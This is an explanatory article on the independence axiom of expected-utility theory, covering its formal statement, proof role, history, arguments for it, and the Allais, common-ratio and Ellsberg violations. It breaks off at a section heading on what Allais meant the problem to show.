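# The independence axiom of expected-utility theory, its critics, and geometric rationality

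## What does the independence axiom say, and what does it do?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice between options with uncertain results. A rational agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The independence axiom is one of four conditions on preference that together imply this rule. Roughly, an agent who satisfies the axiom and prefers one gamble to another keeps that preference when both gambles are mixed with the same chance of some third result.

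The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the expected-utility rule in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) without writing down the independence axiom. The economist Jacob Marschak added it in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950), as a fourth postulate that, together with three others, makes utility the quantity whose expectation a rational person maximises. Economists and philosophers have argued about it ever since. According to Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, critics of expected utility often target independence and build their rival theories by weakening it. A recent critic, Scott Garrabrant, rejects it for the sake of fairness between people or between the parts of one agent, and calls his alternative geometric rationality.

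### Lotteries and mixtures

The axioms concern preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with nonnegative probabilities that add up to one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes an outcome to be a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about, not only money. A sure outcome is a lottery with one entry, so a ranking of lotteries includes a ranking of outcomes.

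Suppose a game show has three prizes: a car, some cash and a vacation. With the prizes in that order, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is the lottery with a 20% chance of the car, a 50% chance of the cash and a 30% chance of the vacation. Li (2025) uses this example in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, which sets out expected-utility theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

A mixture of two lotteries A and B, written pA + (1−p)B, gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The probability of each outcome in the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities in A and B. If A is (0.7, 0.3, 0) and B is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), then 0.6A + 0.4B gives the car with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the whole mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

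A mixture of A and B is like a two-stage game in which a weighted coin decides between A and B, and the agent then plays whichever came up. The theory treats this game as identical to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities, an assumption economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. For example, suppose a fair coin decides between C and a second fair coin toss, which decides between A and B. This reduces to a 50% chance of C and a 25% chance each of A and B.

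Modern statements of the theorem rarely list reduction as an axiom, because defining a mixture as an average of probabilities already includes it. Reduction is still an assumption, since someone who enjoys or hates the suspense of a second draw does not regard the two games as equivalent. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) formulates a broader reduction principle, that preferences between uncertain acts should depend only on their probability distributions over outcomes. The paper revisits the dispute over independence between the economist Maurice Allais and the statistician Leonard Savage, and suggests that their disagreement could be better understood as one about reduction and transitivity.

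### The four axioms

An agent whose preferences satisfy the following four conditions is a VNM agent, after von Neumann and Morgenstern. The examples of violations are Gustafsson's.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Someone torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country, who can neither rank the two nor call them equally good, violates it.
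- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An academic violates it who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant one to the full one.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of A and C is worse. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no chance of death whatever for the second bar, violates it.
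- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when he or she prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone violates it who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, and yet prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.

In the last example, let C be nothing and p be two thirds. The sure million then becomes a two-in-three chance of a million, and the even chance of $3 million becomes a one-in-three chance. The second choice is therefore the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options. Independence requires the same preference in both choices, but many people's choices violate this requirement.

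C replaces A or B, though it is often misread as an addition to them. HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a page on the history of economic thought, illustrates this with two travel agencies. One gives away a ticket to Paris, the other a ticket to London, and the customer prefers Paris. Each agency then introduces a 20% chance that the customer will get vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. The vouchers would go well with a London ticket, but the customer can't win both, so the vouchers are equally useful whichever agency they come from and give the customer no reason to switch. The axiom therefore allows people to value goods more in combination, as they do left and right shoes. It excludes only a similar interaction between the alternative branches of a lottery.

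### Three strengths of the axiom

Writers use "independence" for conditions of different strength, and Gustafsson distinguishes three. In each, C is any third lottery and p is any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Under the weak strict-preference version, an agent who prefers A to B does not prefer the mixture pB + (1−p)C to the mixture pA + (1−p)C, but may be indifferent between them. The strong strict-preference version rules out this indifference and requires the agent to prefer pA + (1−p)C. Under the biconditional weak-preference version, A is at least as good as B exactly when the mixture containing A is at least as good as the mixture containing B. Indifference between A and B then carries over to the mixtures, and one can infer a preference between A and B from a preference between the mixtures.

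The strong strict-preference version, together with the other three axioms, is enough for the theorem, but the weak version is not. Suppose there is a single prize, and an agent cares only about having some chance of winning it. She considers a 1% chance and a 99% chance equally good, and either better than no chance. Her preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy continuity, which only constrains preferences among three lotteries ranked one above the other, because she has just two levels of preference. She satisfies the weak version too, because mixing never reverses her preferences. Yet an expected-utility maximiser who wants the prize would prefer a 99% chance to a 1% chance. She violates the strong version because she prefers the prize to nothing, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed half and half with the prize.

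The stronger versions of the axiom differ in form, but Fishburn and Wakker note that the usual ones are equivalent under suitable ordering and continuity conditions, which the other axioms supply. Marschak and the mathematician John Nash both used a version that covers only indifference, in which equally good lotteries stay equally good after mixing. Li lists a strict part and an indifference part side by side. Fishburn and Wakker also note that in 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor needed only the indifference form for half-and-half mixtures. The difference between the weak and stronger versions matters more for arguments that rationality requires the axiom, because an argument can establish the weak version without establishing what the theorem needs.

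### From the axioms to expected utility

The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, b is a best outcome, w is a worst, and the agent prefers b to w. (If she is indifferent between all outcomes, giving them all the same utility represents her preferences.) Write L(q) for the lottery that gives b with probability q and w otherwise.

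Independence first establishes that a larger chance of the best outcome is always better. Let L(q) be the lottery that gives the best outcome b with probability q and the worst outcome w otherwise. The agent prefers b to w, so if q is above zero, independence implies that it still prefers the first when each is mixed with w. Those mixtures are L(q) and w, so the agent prefers L(q) to w. Now take a probability r smaller than q. L(r) is a mixture of L(q) and w, with weight r/q on L(q), and L(q) can be written as a mixture of L(q) with itself in the same proportions. The two mixtures differ only in the remaining part, where one has L(q) and the other has w, so by independence the agent prefers L(q) to L(r).

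Every outcome can now be placed on this scale. For an outcome x between b and w, L(q) is better than x when q is high and worse when q is low, so there is a cut-off in between. The agent must be indifferent between L(q) and x at the cut-off. If L(q) were still better there, then by continuity a lottery with a slightly smaller chance of b would also be better, and the cut-off would be lower. The same reasoning rules out L(q) being worse. The cut-off probability is the utility of x, written u(x), with u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.

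Suppose an agent ranks the car best and the vacation worst, and is indifferent between the cash and a gamble with a 60% chance of the car and a 40% chance of the vacation. If u(car) = 1 and u(vacation) = 0, then u(cash) = 0.6.

The next step is substitution, which is the main use of independence. In a lottery over many outcomes, we replace each outcome in turn with the mixture of b and w that the agent finds exactly as good. By the indifference form of the axiom, each replacement leaves her indifferent between the old lottery and the new one. The result is a compound lottery in which every branch leads to a lottery between b and w.

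Reduction collapses it into a single lottery between b and w. If the original lottery gave outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the overall chance of the best outcome is now

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

which is the expected utility of the original lottery. For (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) on the game show it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5. The agent finds that lottery exactly as good as an even chance between the car and the vacation.

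Any two lotteries reduce in this way to two chances of the best outcome. The agent prefers the larger chance, which is also the larger expected utility. For example, she prefers (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to a lottery that gives her a 45% chance of the car and otherwise the vacation.

The converse is much easier. For anyone who maximises expected utility, the contribution of C cancels in every comparison of mixtures:

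EU(pA + (1−p)C) − EU(pB + (1−p)C) = p × [EU(A) − EU(B)].

Since p is positive, the two differences have the same sign, which is independence in its biconditional form. So an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous satisfies independence if and only if it maximises expected utility. A critic who accepts those three axioms and the reduction of compound lotteries can reject expected-utility maximisation only by rejecting independence.

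### What the utility numbers measure

The values 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes were chosen for convenience. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant leaves every comparison of expected utilities unchanged, much as temperatures carry the same information in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any other change can alter some comparisons. In a paper for the Second Berkeley Symposium, Marschak pointed out that maximising expected utility gives inconsistent results unless all the utility functions in use are linear transforms of each other.

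Utility in this sense carries more information than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker most prefers to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. A walker with the first set of utilities is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a gamble with a one-in-two chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, while a walker with the second set is indifferent when that chance is one in three.

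The utilities of outcomes can change only in scale and zero point, but the ranking of lotteries is only an ordering, so many numerical scales can represent it. For example, if every expected utility is positive, squaring them all leaves the lotteries in the same order. HET Website says early disputants missed this distinction. The theorem shows that on at least one of the scales that fit the agent's preferences, the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes.

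The utility numbers in the theorem represent a person's preferences, not how intensely she likes each outcome. Classic utilitarians such as Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but in the theorem u(cash) = 0.6 means that she is indifferent between the cash and a 60% chance of the car. It does not follow that the cash would bring her 60% as much delight as the car. Two people may both have u(cash) = 0.6, one because she likes cash a great deal and the other because she likes it moderately and dislikes taking chances. Economists have long argued over whether the scale also measures strength of preference, and the axioms do not settle the question.

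For the same reason, aversion to risking money doesn't violate independence. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 when a poor man should not. Expected utility theory allows for both, because each additional ducat can be worth less to someone than the one before, and its value can fall faster for the poor. The axioms do not, however, make utilities comparable between people. Each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so one person's 0.6 need not equal another's. Adding, averaging or multiplying utilities across people therefore requires an assumption beyond the axioms.

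### The triangle of lotteries

Any lottery over three outcomes can be drawn as a point in a triangle, a diagram that the HET Website traces to Marschak. The distance to the right is the probability of the worst outcome, the vacation, and the height is the probability of the best, the car. The remaining probability is the chance of the cash. The bottom left corner is therefore the cash for certain, the bottom right corner is the vacation for certain, and the top corner is the car for certain. Lotteries with no chance of cash lie on the sloping edge from the top corner to the bottom right. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them, closer to the one with the greater weight. Preference increases up and to the left.

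An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Independence makes all these curves straight. If lotteries A and B are equally good, mixing each with B in the same proportions turns A into pA + (1−p)B, a point on the line between A and B, and leaves B unchanged. Independence implies that the agent is indifferent between that point and B, so the entire line from A to B belongs to the same curve.

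It also makes them parallel. Mix A and B with some third lottery C anywhere in the triangle. Both points move towards C by the same proportion, so the line between the new points is a smaller copy of the line from A to B and runs in the same direction. By independence the new points are equally good, which means that the indifference curve through them has the old slope. In terms of utilities the slope is

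[u(cash) − u(vacation)] / [u(car) − u(cash)],

which for the game show is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. To accept one more percentage point of risk of the vacation, the agent wants one and a half more points of chance of the car, with both coming out of the chance of the cash. No probability appears in the formula, so she trades at this rate everywhere in the triangle, whether she began near certainty or with long odds.

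Preferences can have a numerical representation without independence. It is enough that they are complete, transitive, and continuous in the somewhat stronger sense that a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference. When every lottery lies somewhere between the car and the vacation in value, and a larger chance of the car instead of the vacation is always better, we can construct the representation by applying the calibration step to whole lotteries. We find the point on the sloping edge that is exactly as good as the lottery, and use the chance of the car at that point as the lottery's value. Without independence, however, we lose the substitution step, so the value of a lottery is no longer guaranteed to be the average of the values of its outcomes.

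A made-up agent illustrates the difference. It values a lottery at the chance of the car minus the square of the chance of the vacation. Its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, but its indifference curves are parabolas. The cash for sure has value 0, and so does a lottery with a 25% chance of the car, 25% of the cash and 50% of the vacation, since 0.25 − 0.5² = 0. A half-and-half mixture of the two gives a 12.5% chance of the car and a 25% chance of the vacation, so its value is 0.125 − 0.25² = 0.0625. The agent therefore prefers a coin toss between two equally good options to either one outright, which independence forbids.

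### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The axiom is easy to confuse with the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name for several conditions about which options are available. For example, a diner who picks chicken over fish should not switch to fish on hearing that the kitchen also has steak. In Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting, the corresponding condition is that a group's ranking of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. The third item in these conditions is another option, whereas C in the independence axiom is a possible result whichever of the two lotteries the agent picks.

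The agent with the parabolas satisfies the menu condition but violates the independence axiom. It gives every lottery a fixed value and always takes the highest, so adding another option never changes the order of the first two. Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining contains a condition of each kind: a substitution principle for lotteries, and a rule that the bargain two parties reach should not change when agreements they would not have chosen become unavailable.

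### How the axiom came to be stated

Readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book could not find independence among its axioms, though the theorem plainly seemed to need it, and Fishburn and Wakker describe great confusion as a result. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used "utility" to mean, in effect, a class of lotteries that the agent finds equally good, and they applied mixing directly to these classes. Mixing classes makes sense only if the result does not depend on which member of each class goes into the mixture. This condition is the indifference form of independence, so the axiom entered the theory through the notation and was not listed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing classes to adding masses, which makes sense only because the mass of two joined objects does not change when another object of equal mass replaces one of them. Experiment supports this fact about masses,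 but Fishburn and Wakker remark that the independence axiom has no such support for preferences.

Norman Dalkey, who discussed these questions with colleagues at the RAND Corporation, worked this out in 1949, but few people noticed. Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation in 1952. By then, Marschak had circulated a version of his paper (1948), Herman Rubin had written down an "if and only if" form of the axiom (1949), and Marschak's and Nash's papers had appeared in the same issue of *Econometrica* (1950). Drawing on letters and personal communications, Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) consider it plausible that Nash found the condition on his own, while Marschak's paper grew out of exchanges with several people at the Cowles Commission, an economic research institute.

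Fishburn and Wakker report that the economist Paul Samuelson named Marschak as the first to point the axiom out to him, in 1950, though some accounts, including HET Website's, credit Samuelson with discovering it independently. Savage and Milton Friedman had claimed in 1948 that a weaker condition was enough, namely that a mixture is never better than both of its components or worse than both. Samuelson convinced Savage by letter that the theorem needs the full axiom, and Savage convinced Samuelson, who had hesitated, that a rational person ought to satisfy it.

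Savage then adapted the axiom to situations where the probabilities are not given, as the sure-thing principle. In his informal example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy it even without knowing who will win. Under the slightly different version commonly used today, states of the world in which two acts have the same result should not affect the choice between them. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate this version with bets on a race between three horses.

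| Winner | Bet f pays | Bet g pays | Bet f′ pays | Bet g′ pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | $3 | $3 | $4 | $4 |
| Horse 2 | $0 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Horse 3 | $7 | $5 | $7 | $5 |

If horse 1 wins, f and g pay the same, so the choice between them should depend on the other two rows. In those rows, f′ matches f and g′ matches g, so anyone who prefers f to g should also prefer f′ to g′.

By itself, this principle is weaker than expected utility. Given at least three events that matter to the agent, and the usual ordering and continuity conditions, the principle holds exactly when the agent ranks bets by a sum V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ of separate value functions, one for each event. These functions need not be one utility function multiplied by different probabilities. For example, a dollar may be worth more to the agent when horse 2 wins.

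Fishburn and Wakker conclude that the sure-thing principle and the independence axiom are equivalent when the probabilities are known and the agent cares only about the lottery that a bet produces. If the possibilities are divided into n equally likely events, shuffling the payments among those events does not change the lottery, so the agent must be indifferent to it. This holds for every set of payments only if the n value functions, one for each event, are the same apart from a constant. Up to a constant, their sum is then n times the average of one function over the events, and that average is expected utility. Continuity extends the result to unequal probabilities. The equivalence depends on the reduction principle, so an agent who cares about more than the final probabilities can accept the sure-thing principle and still violate the independence axiom.

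## What reasons are there to accept it?

Paul Samuelson became one of the axiom's best-known defenders, but *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) describes him as a severe critic of the theory at first. Savage won him over in 1950 with a book-making argument, in which a person who violates the theory accepts a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Samuelson then found a reason that he considered more convincing and that doesn't involve bets, which is that only one of a lottery's possible results can happen.

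### Outcomes that exclude each other

Consumers often have good reason to value goods in combination rather than one at a time. Someone may prefer tea to coffee when there is lemon on the tray, and coffee to tea when there is cream. The value of the tray is then not a sum of separate values for the drink and the lemon or cream. In his 1940 doctoral dissertation, Samuelson worked out when such a sum is possible: the rate at which a consumer would trade one good for another must not depend on the amounts of the remaining goods. Fishburn and Wakker point out that this condition has the same mathematical form as the sure-thing principle, with goods in place of states of the world. A defender of independence therefore has to explain why the condition should hold for lotteries when it often fails for consumer goods.

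Samuelson argued that nobody consumes the branches of a lottery together, just as the travel agencies' customer could not win both the London ticket and the theatre vouchers. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), he wrote that "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'" had convinced him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already made the same point in their book, and Dalkey and Marschak had repeated it.

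Critics reply that mutually exclusive outcomes can still matter jointly. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that a person choosing between A and B can take more risk if the common result C is a large safety net, because she is "one agent facing the total distribution". The safety net is a poor illustration because she receives C only when she receives neither A nor B, so it cannot cover a loss from B. Savings that she keeps whatever happens would cover such a loss, but they would also change the outcomes of A and B, and independence allows her preference to change when those outcomes do.

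A better example involves a limit on overall risk. The trustees of a pension fund want the highest return they can get with at most a 5% chance of insolvency. Strategy A carries a 2% chance, and strategy B earns more but carries an 8% chance, so they choose A. Now suppose a court is equally likely to approve or block a merger that would remove all risk of insolvency, and the strategy will matter only if the court blocks it. The overall chance of insolvency is then 1% with A and 4% with B, so the trustees choose B. This switch violates independence, although no outcome in one branch makes an outcome in the other more or less pleasant.

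A defender of the axiom can answer that if the court blocks the merger, the pensioners face an 8% risk, and the merger they might have had does nothing to reduce it. The trustees can reply that they are choosing before the ruling, when the chance of insolvency is 4%. Samuelson's observation removes the usual reason for valuing things in combination, so anyone who violates the axiom needs a different reason, such as a concern with overall risk. It doesn't settle the disagreement between the defender and the trustees.

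Regret is another candidate. HET Website changes its example of the two travel agencies by replacing the theatre vouchers with a film set in Paris. Regret at missing the trip may spoil the film for a customer who had hoped for the ticket to Paris, while one who had hoped for London may enjoy it. A defender of the axiom can treat the film with regret and the film without it as two different outcomes. The agencies then no longer share a common result, so the axiom does not apply.

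### The businessman and dominance

Savage's argument that the businessman should buy the property because he would buy it whichever candidate won is hard to resist when the winner determines the result of the purchase. If the property will gain $20,000 under one candidate and $10,000 under the other, buying is better than not buying whoever wins. This follows from dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if its result is at least as good in every possible event and better in at least one.

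The blog post *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) quotes a principle of this kind from Savage's 1950 letter to Samuelson and says it was what finally persuaded Samuelson. According to Baccelli and Hartmann's *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Savage also presented the sure-thing principle as an informal dominance condition, which he used to motivate two formal postulates. One is the condition about shared results that economists now usually call the sure-thing principle. The other is that the ranking of outcomes should not depend on the state they occur in.

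Dominance does not imply the modern condition. For example, a bettor might value a bet at the average of its mean payment and its lowest possible payment. Raising the payment in any state raises the mean and never lowers the minimum, so she always respects dominance. She compares the bets f and g from the earlier horse race, with each of the three horses equally likely to win, and then compares f₀ and g₀, versions of the same bets that pay nothing if horse 1 wins.

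| Bet | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 | Mean | Lowest | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $3 | $0 | $7 | $3.33 | $0 | $1.67 |
| g | $3 | $1 | $5 | $3.00 | $1 | $2.00 |
| f₀ | $0 | $0 | $7 | $2.33 | $0 | $1.17 |
| g₀ | $0 | $1 | $5 | $2.00 | $0 | $1.00 |

She prefers g to f, but f₀ to g₀, although the two pairs differ only in the common payment for horse 1. When that payment is $3, g guarantees her at least a dollar. When it is $0, neither bet guarantees anything, and she chooses the one with the higher mean.

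Dominance does not rule out her preferences, because neither bet in a pair is better in every state. Bets g and g₀ pay more if horse 2 wins, and f and f₀ pay more if horse 3 wins. To reach independence, Savage's reader has to apply dominance to gambles as well as to final results. She would have to reason that "if horse 1 loses, I would rather hold g₀, and if horse 1 wins it makes no difference, so I should choose g₀ now". This treats the remaining gamble as a prize with the same value whether it stands alone or forms part of a larger bet, which someone who cares about the risk of the whole bet denies. Fishburn and Wakker note a similar gap in Friedman and Savage's informal 1952 derivation of independence, since a gamble conditional on an event is not readily identified with the same gamble standing alone.

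The philosopher Rachael Briggs offers a more practical reason for the principle, which Lara Buchak discusses in a reply. Someone who accepts it can ignore every state in which her options have the same outcome, and most decisions contain many such states. Someone who violates it can't simplify her decisions this way, because a state that her choice cannot affect may still change which option is best. Buchak, who argues that agents can rationally give extra weight to worse outcomes, grants that her theory has drawbacks but denies that they show such agents to be irrational. She seems right about this drawback, since a person can decide without a useful simplification and not thereby make a mistake.

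### The comparison with evidence

In *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, Benja Fallenstein defends independence by comparing it to a rule about belief. In the post's example, a powerful being called Omega offers a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case the player gets a science-fiction book whatever the bet. If the player knew Omega was still there, heads would be the better bet, and if Omega had left, the bet would make no difference. So the player should bet on heads.

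Fallenstein likens this to how evidence works. If some possible result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and none would make it less likely, one should already consider it more likely. Fallenstein calls independence "equivalent" to the same rule for actions: if some possible result would make an action more attractive than it now seems and none would make it less attractive, one should already find it more attractive.

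The rule about belief follows from the laws of probability. For an experiment with results E and not-E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E).

The present probability of H is a weighted average of its two possible future probabilities, so it cannot be lower than both. No similar law applies to how attractive actions are. An expected-utility maximiser's valuations do average in this way, but the dispute is about whether a rational person's must.

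Some attitudes change in a predictable direction without any irrationality. Before looking at a tossed coin, a person is unsure how it fell, but she knows that she will be sure once she looks, whatever she sees. The attractiveness of a gamble can also change predictably if it depends partly on how spread out the results are. Suppose the bettor values a gamble at the average of its mean and its minimum, and she faces an equal chance of a sure $6 and of a second gamble that pays $0 or $20 with equal probability. She values the whole at $4, because its mean is $8 and its minimum is $0. If she learns that she will get the $6, the value rises to $6, and if she learns that she will get the second gamble, it rises to $5. The value rises in both cases because she cares about the worst case, not because she miscalculates probabilities. Still, it looks odd that either piece of news would be good, and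 this oddness gives Fallenstein's comparison its intuitive appeal.

Fallenstein's rule, taken literally, is also weaker than independence. Under it, a mixture can't be worse than both of its components, and under the matching rule for bad news, it can't be better than both. Together these rules amount to betweenness, the condition that Friedman and Savage wrongly thought sufficient in 1948. Betweenness makes the indifference curves in the triangle straight but not necessarily parallel. To get the full axiom, Fallenstein would have to apply the rule to comparisons between two actions, as the Omega example does. The rule would then be that one should already have any preference that no possible news would reverse, and the bettor with f₀ and g₀ rejects that rule.

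### Free information

Suppose the bettor is about to choose between f₀ and g₀, and a friend offers to tell her, for free, whether horse 1 will win. Both bets pay nothing if it wins. If she learns that it will lose, horses 2 and 3 are equally likely to win. She would then value f₀ at $1.75, because its mean is $3.50 and its minimum is $0, and g₀ at $2, because its mean is $3 and its minimum is $1. She would therefore choose g₀.

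She can foresee this. If she accepts the tip, she will in effect end up with g₀, which she now values at $1.00. If she refuses it, she will choose f₀, which she values at $1.17. She would therefore pay up to about 17 cents to avoid being told.

An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to refuse information if it is free and private and does not change the outcomes. After each possible piece of news, she picks the option that is then best, which is at least as good as the one she would have picked without the news. The value she now assigns to getting the news is the probability-weighted average of the values of these later choices, so it cannot be lower than the value of choosing without the news.

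Refusing information can be reasonable when knowing is itself part of the outcome, as it is for a reader who doesn't want to learn the murderer's name before the last chapter or a patient who dreads a diagnosis. The bettor, however, objects only to what she would do if she knew which horse will lose. If she could commit to f₀ before hearing the tip, the tip would do her no harm. Her aversion therefore requires both preferences that violate independence and a habit of reevaluating her remaining options after hearing the news. Peter Hammond's theorem, which derives independence from conditions on plans, and the money-pump arguments rely on the same combination.

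She doesn't lose for certain by refusing the tip, either. If she pays 10 cents to avoid it and bets on f₀, she ends up 10 cents worse off than with the tip if horse 1 wins, $1.10 worse off if horse 2 wins, and $1.90 better off if horse 3 wins. On average she gains 23 cents. Paying to stay ignorant is still a drawback, because information normally helps people make better decisions. But refusing is sensible given that she expects to choose later against her present judgement. If she is at fault, it is because her judgements before and after hearing the tip conflict, and a critic of independence may think she should resolve the conflict by keeping to her original choice.

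### How much rests on reduction

The arguments from exclusive outcomes and from dominance concern lotteries presented in stages. For example, a coin toss decides between two prizes, one of which may itself be a lottery, and the agent asks whether improving that prize improves the whole lottery. The economist Uzi Segal separated this question from the reduction of compound lotteries. Fishburn and Wakker list him among those who split independence into several principles and then drop the least tenable one.

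Compound independence requires an agent who prefers A to B to also prefer a two-stage game with A as one of its prizes to the same game with B in place of A. Compound independence and reduction together imply the independence axiom. An agent who satisfies compound independence but not reduction can violate the axiom for one-stage lotteries.

The bettor can do this by valuing two-stage games from the end backwards. Suppose the first part of the race shows whether horse 1 has won and, if it has not, the second part decides between horses 2 and 3. She replaces the second part with its value to her, $1.75 for f₀ and $2 for g₀, then applies her usual rule to a one-in-three chance of nothing and a two-in-three chance of that value. This gives about $0.58 for f₀ and $0.67 for g₀, so she prefers g₀, as compound independence requires. If she sees only the overall probabilities, she still prefers f₀.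 These two preferences contradict each other only if a bet must have the same value in its two-stage and single-stage forms.

Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, calls reduction an often forgotten axiom, perhaps because it seems so compelling. Fallenstein accepts a broad form of the principle but says that it is "not at all a mild assumption". The defence in the post is that the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, so only their probabilities can distinguish two actions.

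That defence is persuasive when both stages happen at once and the agent has no interest in how the draw is made. Otherwise she would have to value the same bet on the same race at $1.17 in one form and at 58 cents in the other. It is less persuasive when a year separates the stages, unless the description of the outcome includes the wait. A critic who accepts reduction cannot use Segal's separation to defend violating independence. He must reject compound independence, which means denying that replacing a prize in a game with a better one always improves the game.

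## Do people's choices obey it?

People often violate the axiom. Savage himself did so when he first faced a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1952. Researchers have since tested that pair and similar ones in well over a hundred experiments. They still disagree about how often people violate the axiom, how many violations are slips, and whether deliberate violations are evidence against the axiom or against people's rationality.

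### Allais's two choices

Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. She first chooses between 1A and 1B, then between 2A and 2B.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 2B | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

So 1A is a certain million, and 1B offers a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. 2A is an 11% chance of $1 million, and 2B a 10% chance of $5 million. Allais, who stated the amounts in francs, claimed that very prudent people choose 1A and 2B. No utility function allows both:

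1A over 1B: u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M) + 0.01u($0), so 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0).

2B over 2A: 0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0), so 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M).

An expected-utility maximiser chooses 1A and 2A if the first million is worth more than ten times as much to her as the next four million combined. If it is worth less than that, she chooses 1B and 2B.

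Let L be a lottery with ten chances in eleven of $5 million and otherwise nothing. The first choice is between $1 million and L, with an 89% chance of $1 million mixed into both options. The second is the same, except that the 89% chance is of nothing. Independence requires the person to make both choices according to their preference between $1 million and L.

This restatement relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, because nobody was offered L as a prize. Anyone who chooses 1A and 2B may therefore be violating reduction rather than independence. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) explains that the experimental results don't logically determine which of the two is violated. Most theorists blame independence, partly because rival theories are easier to develop mathematically if they keep reduction.

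### Scaling down the chances

In the common-ratio effect, people change their preference when the chances of winning shrink in the same proportion for both options, as in the earlier example with prizes of $1 million and $3 million. *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, gives an example with hypothetical sums in Israeli money. Of 95 people asked to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% took the 3,000. When both chances were cut to a quarter, to a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% of them took the chance of 4,000.

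The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of winning nothing mixed into each option, so independence requires the same preference in both pairs. Since 80% and 65% add up to 145%, at least 45% of the group must have switched preferences.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a similar conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between the first two bets below and draws one ball, then does the same with the last two.

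| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. A yellow ball pays nothing under either of the first two bets and $100 under either of the last two, so by the sure-thing principle yellow should not affect either choice. Without the yellow column, both choices are between red and black, yet people typically favour red in the first and black in the second. No assignment of probabilities to the colours fits these preferences either if people simply want the best chance of $100, because the first preference implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

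The independence axiom for lotteries does not apply to Ellsberg's problem, because the probability of drawing black is not stated. The motive also differs, since the person in Allais's problem knows every probability and gives special weight to certainty, while the person in Ellsberg's avoids bets whose odds she does not know. One could consistently defend one attitude and reject the other.

### What Allais meant the problem to show

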